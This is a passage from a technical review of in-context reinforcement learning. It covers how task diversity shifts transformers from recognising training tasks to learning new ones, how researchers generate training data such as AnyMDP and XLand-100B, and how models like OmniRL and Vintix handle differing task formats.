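Kirsch and colleagues had observed the switch in classification, where every example comes with the right answer. They made tasks from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random matrix and shuffling the labels. Their transformer read scrambled images with their labels and predicted the label of the next image. When trained on few tasks, it memorised them. When trained on more, its predictions improved as it read more examples, but only on the training tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, they also improved on new scramblings and on Fashion MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. After 99 examples, the transformer classified 62% of the clothing correctly, compared with 51% for a network trained on the same examples by gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, it classified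 only 19% correctly.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem for which they could calculate what a perfect recogniser and a perfect learner would do. Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers, and the transformer predicts y = w·x + noise from up to 16 examples. The perfect recogniser averages the training lists w_i, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

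ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i proportional to exp( −Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ² )

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The perfect learner uses ridge regression, which calculates an estimate directly from the examples:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs, y contains the targets and I is the identity matrix.

Up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recogniser. With more tasks, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks made the model more like the recogniser, while above it the extra training made the model more like the learner.

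This is a direct counterexample to the idea that training on prediction can only produce recognition. But the recogniser has the lowest possible training loss, so the transformer learned new tasks only because it didn't fully minimise that loss. This gives sceptics some support, because a larger network may get closer to the minimum. Raventós and colleagues found that adding layers or widening the network raised the threshold, the number of training tasks at which it switched from recognising tasks to learning new ones. A network with four narrower layers switched at about 2,900 tasks, several times fewer than the main eight-layer network needed. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. The networks of Kirsch and colleagues had to be large enough to generalise at all, so size seems to help at first, but with a fixed set of tasks it may later favour recognition.

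More recent work supports the general picture. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses the predictions and attention patterns of transformers trained on between 8 and 1,024 random transition matrices to identify memorising and generalising phases. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that a transformer trained on varied tasks can have negligible error on a task with zero probability density in training. Lee and colleagues' guarantee for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer does not cover such a task. However, the new proof assumes that the inputs have the same distribution as in training.

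Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) show in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* that that restriction can matter a great deal. They analysed simplified transformers that learn new regression tasks but also build the statistics of the training inputs into their weights. If a one-layer model with a long context is trained on a single input with variance 1, and the variance then rises to 3, their formula gives four times the error of always predicting zero. Varying the input statistics during training produced a more general procedure and made extra layers useful. A network can therefore learn new tasks that differ in ways it saw vary during training, yet do poorly when something that was fixed in training changes.

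### How AnyMDP generates decision problems

*Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in reinforcement learning. The experiment first needed a new source of tasks, because many existing generators change only the goal, layout or appearance of one game, and decision problems drawn entirely at random tend to be too easy.

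Their generator, AnyMDP, creates Markov decision processes, which are tasks where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. The main version has 16 to 128 states and five actions. For each task, the program arranges the states in a hidden order and starts episodes near the bottom. Some states may be pitfalls that end the episode, and the top state may be a goal that also ends it. The program then draws random transition probabilities, but it limits how many places one step can climb and ensures that random play tends to move back down. The chance of being in a state under random play therefore falls exponentially with the state's height in the order. The program then divides these average probabilities among the five actions so that each action leads to different states.

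The average reward for moving from state s to state s′ with action a is

r(s′) + c(s, a) + v(s) − v(s′)

The first term tends to be larger for higher states, and c is a random penalty or bonus for the action. The v terms largely cancel out over a long path, but they can mislead an agent that looks only one step ahead. The program then calculates the best policy and keeps the task only if the top state is worth sufficiently more than the starting states and the policy moves among enough states. The resulting tasks were harder for two standard algorithms, Q-learning and PPO, than tasks from Garnet, an older random generator.

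### Separating the policy that acts from the policy to imitate

Wang, Shao and colleagues used AnyMDP to train a model called OmniRL. A behaviour policy generates the transitions, and it can change from one episode to the next. It may be random, short-sighted, optimal, optimal with added noise, or a conventional algorithm that is still learning. A separate reference policy, which is always optimal, labels every step with the action it would have taken. Because the program knows all the probabilities and rewards, it can calculate these labels exactly. The loss is

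L(θ) = − Σ_t w_t · log p_θ(a*_t | h_{t−1}, s_t)

where a*_t is the reference action in state s_t, h_{t−1} is the history so far and w_t is a weight for that step.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer already separates these two roles, but each of its training examples has only one labelled state. OmniRL labels every state in a sequence during training, so 12,000 steps give 12,000 examples. The variety of behaviour also prepares the model for contexts that contain its own mistakes. On the same AnyMDP data, OmniRL did much better than Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

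Each recorded action has a tag for the kind of policy that chose it. Without the tag, the model could treat any action in its context as expert advice, a problem that Lee and colleagues' compliance condition rules out. During training, the program replaces about 15% of the tags with "unknown", the tag that the model's own actions always get at test time.

OmniRL has about 44 million parameters and uses a form of attention that compresses the past into a fixed-size memory. Wang, Shao and colleagues first trained it on 512,000 sequences of 12,000 steps each, about 6 billion steps in total. When they tested it on a million steps, its prediction loss began to rise after 80,000, so they added a second training stage with 12,000 sequences of 512,000 steps each.

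### The change between 1,000 and 10,000 tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of tasks by building four datasets, each with 128,000 sequences, from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 distinct tasks. All the tasks had 16 states and five actions. The table shows how far the loss fell from the start of the context to its lowest later point, as a percentage of the starting loss. Some figures are lower limits because training ended before the model had stopped improving.

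| Distinct training tasks | Fall in loss on training tasks | Fall in loss on new tasks | Steps to an 80% fall, training tasks | Steps to an 80% fall, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 81.0% | 17.9% | 880 | Never |
| 1,000 | Over 65.4% | 38.0% | Never | Never |
| 10,000 | At least 86.6% | 84.4% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | At least 84.5% | At least 84.8% | 5,200 | 5,100 |

With 100 training tasks, the model plainly just recognises tasks, but with 128,000 it performs as well on new tasks as on familiar ones. Looking up stored policies could hardly explain the result in the last row, because sixteen states with five actions each allow about 150 billion policies. If the best actions were evenly spread, the closest of 128,000 stored policies would typically match a new task's best policy in only about 11 of the 16 states.

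The figure of 10,000 is approximate and may not apply to other kinds of task, because the experiment tested no values between 1,000 and 10,000 and covered only one kind. The model trained on 10,000 tasks did best on new tasks after 72,000 training updates and then got worse, while it kept improving on its training tasks. Given enough training, even 10,000 tasks may be few enough to memorise. The experiment also measured prediction loss on recorded play, not return when the model acts for itself.

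The more general model adapted more slowly. On its own training tasks, the model trained on 128,000 tasks needed about six times as many steps to reach an 80% fall as the model trained on 100. A model that recognises tasks needs only enough evidence to tell familiar ones apart, while a model that learns a new task has to find out how each state and action behaves. Wang, Shao and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge in-context learners by their performance late in a long context. That is a fair way to detect learning, but the delay is still a drawback wherever each trial is slow, expensive or dangerous.

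### Transfer outside the generator

Wang, Shao and colleagues also tested OmniRL on tasks outside AnyMDP. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of the best policy. The numbers in brackets are the steps each method needed to come within 1% of its own best score. Q-learning started from scratch on every task, with settings tuned for it.

| Environment | OmniRL trained on AnyMDP | OmniRL trained on Garnet | Q-learning |
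|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking, a grid with a cliff to avoid | 100% (3,000) | 63% (29,000) | 100% (3,100) |
| Frozen Lake, a grid with holes | 99.8% (300) | 75.1% (4,000) | 95.3% (23,600) |
| Frozen Lake with random slipping | 79.5% (7,700) | 31.3% (11,800) | 96% (208,000) |
| Pendulum, normal gravity | 73.4% (33,000) | 0% | 90.2% (2 million) |
| Dark Room, 10 × 10 | 91.7% (2,800) | 75.6% (20,800) | 89% (31,100) |
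| Five-armed bandits | 82.5% (103) | 46.6% (33) | 92.1% (100) |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only recognises training tasks. The model had never trained on a grid world or a pendulum, yet it usually learned in far fewer steps than Q-learning. The kind of variety in the training tasks also matters, since training on easier random tasks transferred much less well (see the Garnet column). *Learning In-Context Decision Making with Synthetic MDPs*, a workshop paper, similarly reports that agents trained only on simple random processes performed comparably to agents trained on data from real environments.

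But the transfer tasks were more like the AnyMDP training tasks than their names suggest. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that, with the states suitably ordered, the transfer tasks have the same banded transitions as AnyMDP, and their most valuable states are also the hardest to reach by chance. They divided the pendulum's continuous states into 60 classes and adjusted the rewards of several environments by hand, which they say was important for good results. OmniRL also scored below Q-learning, a textbook method, on slippery ice, the pendulum and bandits. Bandits are the simplest reinforcement learning problem, and a fully general learner should do at least as well as Q-learning on them.

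They also tested a language model on Frozen Lake with most of the help from prior knowledge removed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, was given the game's name and rewards, but only a number for each state and no map. It reached the goal in under 2% of attempts, about the same as random play, even after up to 500 episodes. OmniRL reached the goal every time when the ice was not slippery and 60% of the time when it was, compared with 75% for the best policy. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison is better evidence about OmniRL than about what language models can do now.

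Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, went further and inspected the weights. They trained a single attention layer on random tasks to reproduce one update of SARSA, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of an action as w·φ, where φ is a list of features of the state and action:

w ← w + (α/n) Σ [ r + γ w·φ′ − w·φ ] φ

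Here α is the step size, n the number of transitions in the context, γ the discount factor and φ′ the features at the next step. As the number of training tasks rose from 100 to 5,000, the layer's return on new tasks increased from 0.30 to 0.41, compared with 0.42 for SARSA itself. Its weights also came to match those that implement the formula exactly. The same fixed weights solved a small cliff-walking task in 4.56 steps on average, compared with 4.50 for the best policy and about 53 for random play.

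This proves that fixed weights can hold a learning rule instead of a list of tasks. However, the update was the training target and a separate program chose the actions, so the result does not show that such a rule would emerge on its own. The layer also used a simplified, linear form of attention. With the softmax attention of ordinary transformers, the return levelled off below 0.14.

### Testing whether the models are Bayesian samplers

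The sceptical argument relies on the theory that a trained model averages over possible tasks. Chen and colleagues tested this theory with two conditions that any exact Bayesian sampler must meet, whichever tasks it averages over.

The first is that action probabilities should depend only on the relevant totals, which in an ordinary bandit are the number of pulls of each arm and the sum of its rewards. Two wins followed by a loss on an arm should lead to the same probabilities as a loss followed by two wins. Chen and colleagues call this sufficient-statistic invariance.

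The second condition, the martingale property, is that a model's current probability estimate should equal the average of its possible estimates after the next observation, weighted by how likely each is. In the earlier example of two equally likely bandits, where arm A pays with probability 0.8 or 0.2 and arm B with 0.5, one win on A raises the probability that A is better to 0.8. A second pull of A wins with probability 0.68, which raises the probability that A is better to about 0.94, and loses with probability 0.32, which lowers it to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as before the second pull.

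Chen and colleagues tested small transformers with four layers and 32 numbers per token on three kinds of bandit. Two had five arms, with either normally distributed or win-or-lose rewards, and the third had ten arms whose rewards depended on two shared features. To test the first condition, they sorted the record by reward or replaced individual rewards without changing each arm's total. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer's average action probabilities changed in every test. Redesigning the network to ignore order removed the effect of sorting, but the new network still failed when they replaced the rewards.

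The martingale test requires a model that can generate future rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling. DPT′ failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two.

The DPT′ result is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect model would fail. The best action's reward is higher on average than the reward of an action that only might be best. In the two-bandit example, a perfect DPT′ with no experience would generate a win on A with probability 0.4, a loss on A with probability 0.1, and a pull of B otherwise. Its later belief in A would average 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.59, up from 0.5. GDPT's failures are better evidence because it learns from rewards that followed the recorded actions.

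These deviations need not affect decisions much. On bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's losses closely tracked those of Thompson sampling, even though its action probabilities differed. Each test of the first condition used 5,000 contexts, enough to detect very small average differences. The study shows that these small models are not exact samplers, which weakens any argument, hopeful or sceptical, that assumes the averaging formula fully describes them. But it isn't evidence that they can learn new tasks, because a model that only recognised tasks, and did so imprecisely, would fail the same tests.

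### How far variety answers the objection

The reply to the sceptics is that memorising becomes harder than learning when the training tasks are varied enough. The evidence supports this for regression, scrambled images and decision problems with a modest number of states, so the claim that models can only recognise their training tasks is false in these cases. OmniRL could still be described as recognising which of all possible small decision problems it faces, but across so wide a range this differs little from learning a new task. Model-based reinforcement learning also works out a task's transitions and rewards from experience and then uses them to act well.

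The sceptics' case is stronger on the effects of scale. More training on a fixed set of tasks can push a model back towards recognition, and the regression results suggest that a larger network can do the same. Adding tasks helps only to the extent that they differ in the right ways. AdA, for example, failed on the tool-use task despite billions of training tasks.

Task variety may also hinder later training. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) studied agents that keep updating their weights as the set of tasks changes. More variety improved transfer from one set to the next. But at the highest level of variety, the agents struggled to learn what was specific to each new set, although they continued to learn what the tasks had in common. Replacing the recurrent network with a transformer did not solve the problem.

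The largest gap in the evidence concerns complex tasks. A learner needs more context as the number of states and actions grows, and a robot's camera images allow far more states than OmniRL's 128. On the robot-arm benchmark Meta-World, *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that more varied training environments helped, but entirely new environments remained difficult for every method. The larger version of that test has 45 training environments, while much simpler problems required thousands of training tasks.

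## Whether enough training data can be made

Language models could train on text that people had already written for other reasons, because every passage contains the next word the model has to predict. No comparable body of data exists for in-context agents. Their training data must include rewards, many different tasks and, for each task, either a record of someone getting better at it or labels for the best actions. People who record behaviour usually want to copy it, so they keep the work of experts and discard the earlier failed attempts.

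*XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) compared the main datasets available at the time. The standard datasets for offline reinforcement learning each covered fewer than 100 tasks and mostly contained data from a fixed policy. Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than 60 datasets from robotics laboratories, had 527 tasks, but its demonstrations came mostly from human experts. JAT, an open counterpart of Gato's training data, had 157 tasks and contained only expert data. By comparison, OmniRL needed somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 tasks before it adapted well to new ones. Researchers have therefore had to make their own data, usually in very simple environments.

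### Making XLand-100B

Nikulin and colleagues set out to produce large numbers of learning histories using XLand-MiniGrid, a grid-world version of AdA's training environment. The agent sees a 5 × 5 patch of its surroundings, has six actions and must reach a hidden goal, often after triggering a chain of production rules. The simulation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and a single GPU could train an agent at a million steps per second.

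Nikulin and colleagues generated their data with PPO, a standard method, and a recurrent network. When PPO started from scratch, it never earned any reward on the hardest tasks, so they first trained one agent on 65,000 tasks at once for 25 billion steps, showing it the goal and rules of each. They then trained a copy of this agent on each of about 30,000 tasks, for another billion steps per task, with the goal and rules hidden. They ran 8,192 instances of each task in parallel and saved the histories of 32.

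They dropped about 1,000 tasks because the final return was below 0.3 or the files were damaged. They labelled every step with the action that the fully trained policy would take, as a stand-in for the optimal labels that the Decision-Pretrained Transformer requires.

The finished dataset has 28,876 tasks, 2.5 billion episodes and 112.6 billion transitions. Generating it took 50,000 GPU hours, or about 1.7 per task. Few academic laboratories can afford that, but a large company could. At the same rate, 10,000 GPUs could generate data for a million tasks in about a week. The computing time depends heavily on the simulator, though. Nikulin and colleagues expect that collecting as much data in Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark, would take far longer.

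The histories may be hard to learn from for two reasons. First, each contains 121,856 steps, about 1/8,000 of the experience its source learned from, so most of the experience that led the source to improve is missing. Laskin and colleagues' grid-world histories had a smaller gap of the same kind, because the source ran only 100 copies. Second, many histories begin at a high return because of the pretraining, so they contain little of the early search.

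### What models learned from it

Nikulin and colleagues trained Algorithm Distillation models with 25 million parameters on XLand-100B and on XLand-Trivial-20B, a companion dataset of 10,000 tasks without production rules. They tested each model on 1,024 unseen tasks for 500 episodes, starting from an empty context. With XLand-Trivial-20B, average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4. The source agents had finished at 0.915 on their own tasks, so the model closed only about a fifth of the gap between its starting return and theirs. With XLand-100B, return rose faster but reached a similar level.

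Poor generalisation can explain only part of the result, because the model also did badly on its training tasks when they involved many rules. It had probably not finished learning from the data. Return on unseen tasks increased as the number of training tasks rose from 100 to 3,000, and Nikulin and colleagues concluded that a single pass through the full dataset was not enough. The context may also have been too short. A window of 1,024 steps covers less than 1% of a history, and the source hardly improves within it unless training skips episodes. The result is therefore weak evidence that imitation cannot work on such tasks, but it does show that making the data is only part of what is needed.

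The Decision-Pretrained Transformer did not learn to adapt, even on the trivial tasks. Nikulin and colleagues blame partial observability. They checked this in Dark Key-to-Door, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for finding the key and another 1 for finding the door. When the observation included whether the agent already had the key, the model found both. Without that indicator, its return plateaued at 1.

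The model's context held only earlier episodes, so it had no way to determine whether to look for the key or the door. This is more a fault in the model's input than in its training labels. Lee and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the model also receives the current episode so far, as OmniRL does.

Another agent can be the hidden part of a task. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded learning histories in a cooking game where two players, each with a limited view, prepare and deliver dishes. They then tested the trained models with unfamiliar partners or kitchens. Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer often scored below random play, and their returns stayed flat over repeated episodes.

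The test was deliberately hard, because the training partners were produced by reinforcement learning while the test partners followed hand-written rules. But changing the context length or showing the model its partner's actions did not fix the problem, so a good supply of learning histories is not enough by itself.

### What each method needs from its data

Several groups have looked for ways to make the training data without thousands of training runs. Their methods differ in what the context must contain and where the actions the model learns to predict come from.

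| Method | What the context contains | Where the target actions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | Learning histories | The source algorithm |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Any transitions from the task | An optimal policy |
| Noise distillation | A demonstrator's play with less and less noise | The same noisy play |
| State-Action Distillation | Random transitions | Trying every action in a simulator |
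| Decision Importance Transformer | Mediocre trajectories with rewards | The same trajectories, weighted by estimated value |
| In-context preference optimisation | Pairs of actions, with the better one marked | The preferred actions |

### Adding noise to a demonstrator

In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) create data that resembles a learning history without recording an agent as it learns. They take a demonstrator that can already do the task and, with probability ε, replace its action with a random one. They start ε at 1 and lower it slightly after every step, so the behavior gradually changes from random to expert. They then train a transformer on these records as in Algorithm Distillation. It learns to find unseen goals in Dark Room, Key-to-Door and Watermaze.

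The demonstrator knows where the goal is and drifts towards it before the record contains any reward, so the model has to infer the goal, much as a Decision-Pretrained Transformer does. The drift also reveals the goal, which violates Lee and colleagues' compliance condition. The model still adapted from an empty context in these small environments.

Zisman and colleagues also stopped lowering ε early, so that even the best play in the data was mediocre. The trained models did much better than that play:

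| Environment | Return of the best policy in the data | Return of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

These gains of 74% to 120% are impressive, but the demonstrators were good policies with random mistakes. If ε stops at 0.6 in Dark Room, which has five actions, the demonstrator still takes its preferred action 52% of the time and each of the other four 12%. A model that favours the most common action therefore removes most of the noise. A demonstrator that consistently made the same mistakes would be a harder test.

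The method also fails when success is too rare in the training data. In Key-to-Door, a model trained on play at 30% of the best possible return still improved on its data but had trouble finding the door. At 15%, it failed to learn the task. With the amount of data fixed, results were best when ε fell over about 2,000 episodes per goal. They were worse with 200 episodes, which contained too little exploration, and with 4,000 or 10,000, possibly because the improvement was too gradual to detect within the context.

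Noise distillation avoids the training runs only where a demonstrator already exists. In the grid worlds, a short program given the goal's position could serve as the demonstrator, but Zisman and colleagues had to train agents with PPO for Watermaze. They reported no total saving in computation.

### Labels from random play

*Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) makes training data without a competent policy. Its method, State-Action Distillation, picks a state and tries each possible action there, acting at random for a fixed number of steps after each one. The action followed by the highest discounted return becomes the label for that state. If no attempt earns enough reward, the method picks another state.

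This works in a maze with a single reward at the goal, because the first step that helps a random walker most is also the best first step for an expert. It would fail, for example, where the shortest safe route runs along a cliff. A random walker often falls off there, so its average return would be higher if it first moved away from the edge.

For bandits, Chen and Paternain prove that the label is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the program pulls every arm at least

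N = (8B² / Δ²) · log( (1 + √(1 − δ)) / δ )

times. Here B is the largest possible size of a reward and Δ is the difference in average reward between the best arm and the next best. For slot machines that pay one coin on 30% and 70% of pulls, 184 pulls of each are enough for 95% confidence. With odds of 5% and 6%, the formula gives about 294,000. Random play is cheap in a fast simulator, but labels for closely matched actions may still be expensive.

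In tests on two kinds of bandit, two sizes of Dark Room and the 3D Miniworld, the resulting models performed on average within 12.3% of a Decision-Pretrained Transformer trained with optimal labels when they gathered their own experience, and within 18.6% when given a context of random transitions. On Miniworld, where the agent sees only images, they reached about half the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's performance.

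The number of random steps also needed tuning, and seven worked best in Dark Room. Longer trials labelled more states but with more mistakes, while shorter ones covered only states near the goal. The method handles only discrete actions. It must also be able to place the agent in any state and try every action there, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with a log of past behaviour.

### Mediocre and filtered records

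Companies often hold large records of ordinary, non-expert behaviour. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Decision Importance Transformer for such data. Like Scalable In-Context Q-Learning, the model imitates recorded actions but gives exponentially more weight to those with a higher advantage, which is how much better an action is than the recorded policy's average in that state. The trajectories don't have to be grouped by task. Two other transformers estimate the advantage from the earlier part of each trajectory, using what they learned from all the other trajectories.

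In Dark Room, the training data averaged less than 30% of the optimal return. On unseen goals, the model started below Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer but soon overtook both. It also beat Algorithm Distillation on two control problems, a robot arm reaching for a target and a simulated cheetah matching a speed. On the robot arm, it did clearly worse than the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which was trained with optimal labels.

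The training data was less ordinary than the method's purpose suggests. For Dark Room, Dong and colleagues mixed the actions of an optimal policy with random ones. For the control problems, they sampled from the complete training runs of a conventional algorithm. They expect the method to fail on purely random data. Chen and Paternain tried an earlier version on such data, and in Dark Room their own models earned 42% more reward than that version when the models gathered their own experience.

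Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, keep the learning histories but select the better ones. Each history's score is the sum of two parts:

improvement = (mean return + highest return − lowest return) / (2 × best return for that task)

stability = 1 − (average size of a drop between consecutive episodes) / (best return for that task)

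Suppose the best return is 10. A history that rises from 0 to 10 with a mean of 6 and an average drop of 1 scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. A history that stays at 2 scores 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. For each task, the program always accepts the highest-scoring history, never accepts the lowest-scoring one, and accepts the others with probabilities between 0 and 1. It goes through the histories repeatedly until the new dataset is as large as the old one, so good histories appear several times.

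On four Dark Room problems, filtering raised the average return of Algorithm Distillation by 8.8% and that of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer by 11.9%. When random play made up 30% of the histories, the gains were 27.8% and 12.4%. On eight robot-arm tasks, Algorithm Distillation gained 11.7% on average, though it did slightly worse on one task. Filtering makes better use of the data but does not reduce the work of collecting it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues still ran 100 source agents in every training environment.

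### Preferences in place of rewards

Many records of behaviour contain no rewards, and rewards are hard to define consistently across tasks. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, replace them with comparisons, both in training and in the context at test time. For two actions in the same state, a label marks the preferred one, a⁺, and the other, a⁻. The model T, given the state s and a context D of such comparisons, minimises

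− log σ( β · [ log T(a⁺ | s, D) − λ · log T(a⁻ | s, D) ] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The factor λ lies between 0 and 1. It stops the model from satisfying the comparison merely by making the rejected action very unlikely, without making the preferred one likely.

In Dark Room, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer with rewards and optimal labels did best, but the preference model matched it when the context was high-quality. On the robot arm, the preference model consistently did better. A variant that learned from comparisons of whole trajectories was weaker, but it still clearly improved on the behaviour it had been shown when the context was low- or medium-quality.

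Dong, He and colleagues simulated all the preferences from a reward that they hid from the model. Preferences between single actions favoured the one with the higher advantage under optimal play, which carries more information than a reward would. In Dark Room, for example, two possible moves from an empty square both earn nothing, but the preference usually favours the one that leads towards the goal. A person could give such preferences only if they knew the task well. The tests also prompted the models with up to three trajectories of comparisons instead of starting them with an empty context.

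### An architecture that needs less data

A transformer that learns in context often develops induction heads, attention patterns that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and look up what followed it. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) builds this pattern into the network so that the network does not have to learn it. The added layer searches the context for exact matches to the last one, two or three items. An agent that returns to a square can then look up what happened there before.

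In Key-to-Door, the modified network learned from 7.5 million transitions covering 100 tasks, and its return was close to what Laskin and colleagues reported. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues estimate that the original experiment used 204.8 million transitions, 27 times as many. Laskin and colleagues may have recorded more data than Algorithm Distillation needs, so the saving could be less than 27-fold. But ordinary Algorithm Distillation did much worse on the smaller dataset, even after a long search for good settings, so the modification does reduce the amount of data needed.

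The layer also made training less sensitive to the choice of settings. In one Dark Room experiment, finding a near-optimal model took about 20 random choices of settings with the layer and over 400 without it. But neither network generalised from only 10 goals, so the layer reduces the number of tasks needed but doesn't remove the need for variety.

Exact matching suits grid worlds, where the same state recurs often. For camera images, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues first trained another network to convert each picture into a small grid of codes, and the layer then helped in Miniworld too. They leave continuous joint readings, which almost never repeat exactly, to future work, along with XLand-MiniGrid.

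### Where histories could come from at scale

Generated environments are the most reliable source of training data because they supply rewards, can produce new tasks almost without limit and let researchers save every stage of learning. XLand-100B and the Vintix datasets both come from simulators, and a program can calculate the best actions exactly for AnyMDP's generated tasks. The difficulty is getting enough variety. Nikulin and colleagues point out that all the tasks in XLand-100B share the same observations, actions and underlying structure, so another 100 billion transitions from the same generator would add little of the variety a more general agent needs.

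Game recordings contain scores or results, and human players improve. AlphaStar Unplugged, a collection of StarCraft II games, has 21 billion transitions. Nikulin and colleagues suggest sorting its games by the players' skill ratings to imitate a learning history. The games would then run from weak players to strong ones, but the strong players would not be responding to the weak players' mistakes. Liu and Abbeel tried a similar idea in 2023, ranking existing trajectories by reward. Zisman and colleagues report a flaw in Liu and Abbeel's evaluation, so it is still unclear how well the method works.

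Following the same player from novice to expert would be closer to real learning, though people also learn from guides and from watching others. But StarCraft is a single game, and one match, at about 7,500 transitions, would not fit in the longest context that Nikulin and colleagues used.

Robot logs are further from what in-context training needs. Demonstrations by human experts contain little improvement, and larger collections would have the same defect unless they also included failures. Recording robots while they learn would capture improvement, but it would be slow. XLand-100B's source agents practised each task for a billion steps. At ten steps per second, that would take one robot about three years per task, or about 90,000 robot-years for the whole dataset.

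More efficient algorithms could cut this greatly. A company whose robots already learn on the job could also save their learning histories at little extra cost. It would have to keep the failed attempts in order, and either record some measure of success or add preferences afterwards. A fleet that practises the same few jobs would still produce many histories of few tasks, and Algorithm Distillation has generalised worst from that kind of data.

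## Whether one model can handle very different kinds of task

The obvious way to get more variety is to pool records from many robots, games and simulators, but these records of decisions don't share a vocabulary. Pooling works well for text because nearly all of it does. For example, a recipe and a court judgment have many words in common, and "before" means the same thing in both.

Vintix II, a 2026 model, learns from the pooled records of ten simulators whose formats differ widely. An observation is 2 numbers in a cable-control task and 679 in the largest physics puzzles. An action is one number for balancing a pole and 69 for moving a simulated human body. Episodes average 18 steps in one puzzle and 1,000 in several locomotion tasks. Each step lasts about an hour in a building-energy simulator, where a month takes 729 steps, whereas AdA acted several times a second. Random actions score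 about −6.3 million in one task and close to 0 in many others. Even when two observations have the same length, the third number may be a joint angle in one and a temperature in the other.

Most research on adaptation leaves out differences in states and actions between tasks. Biedenkapp (2026) gives the usual definition in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*. Tasks in a family share their states and actions, while a context changes the starting states, the rewards and the effects of actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) still assume shared states and actions in *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*.

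Such variation can be demanding. In one of Biedenkapp's examples, the action and the context are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The right action in one task is therefore wrong in the other, and an agent that ignores the context cannot tell which action is right. A model given its past rewards can work this out after one attempt. Changes in gravity, weather or goal position are variations of this kind, and adapting to them is a much smaller change than switching from controlling a robot arm to controlling a heating system.

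### Ways to connect different formats

A model can have a separate encoder and decoder for each group of tasks that share a format. The encoder is a small network that turns an observation, an action and a reward into a vector of fixed length. A shared transformer processes these vectors, and the group's decoder turns its output into an action. Each step takes up only one position in the context, however many numbers it contains. But the model cannot handle tasks in a new format without a newly trained encoder and decoder.

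Another option is to divide the range of every number into bins and treat each bin as a word, as Gato did with joint readings. Such a model can in principle read and write any format, but the sequences get long. One step of a simulated humanoid with 376 readings, 17 action values and a reward would take 394 tokens, so a context of 4,096 tokens would hold only ten steps. Bins also make fine movements less precise. And they don't show what the numbers in an unfamiliar format mean, because the same bin can stand for an angle in one task and a temperature in another.

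*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) extends Algorithm Distillation to action sets that are unknown in advance. It gives every action a new random code in each training task, so the model has to learn from its context what each action does and can then handle actions it has never had before. However, the model can't use any prior knowledge of the actions. The method also suits a short list of separate actions much better than 69 continuous joint commands, and it doesn't help with unfamiliar observations.

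Written descriptions can provide a common vocabulary for goals. Zhao and colleagues train a network so that its summary of a task's trajectories matches its encoding of the task's description. On a new task, the model can start from the description alone, and it outperformed earlier methods most clearly when it had no demonstrations. However, a description of the goal does not specify what each of the model's inputs represents, for example which input corresponds to the elbow when the task is to open a door.

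### From Vintix to Vintix II

*Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) extended Algorithm Distillation to 87 training tasks, using separate encoders and decoders. The tasks came from four domains, or families of related tasks: locomotion and similar physics problems, a robot arm, a pair of robot hands, and simulated industrial control. The model had 300 million parameters and learned from 222.7 million transitions produced by noise distillation. The researchers rescaled rewards and observations, which made it harder to tell tasks apart by the size of the numbers and encouraged the model to use its context.

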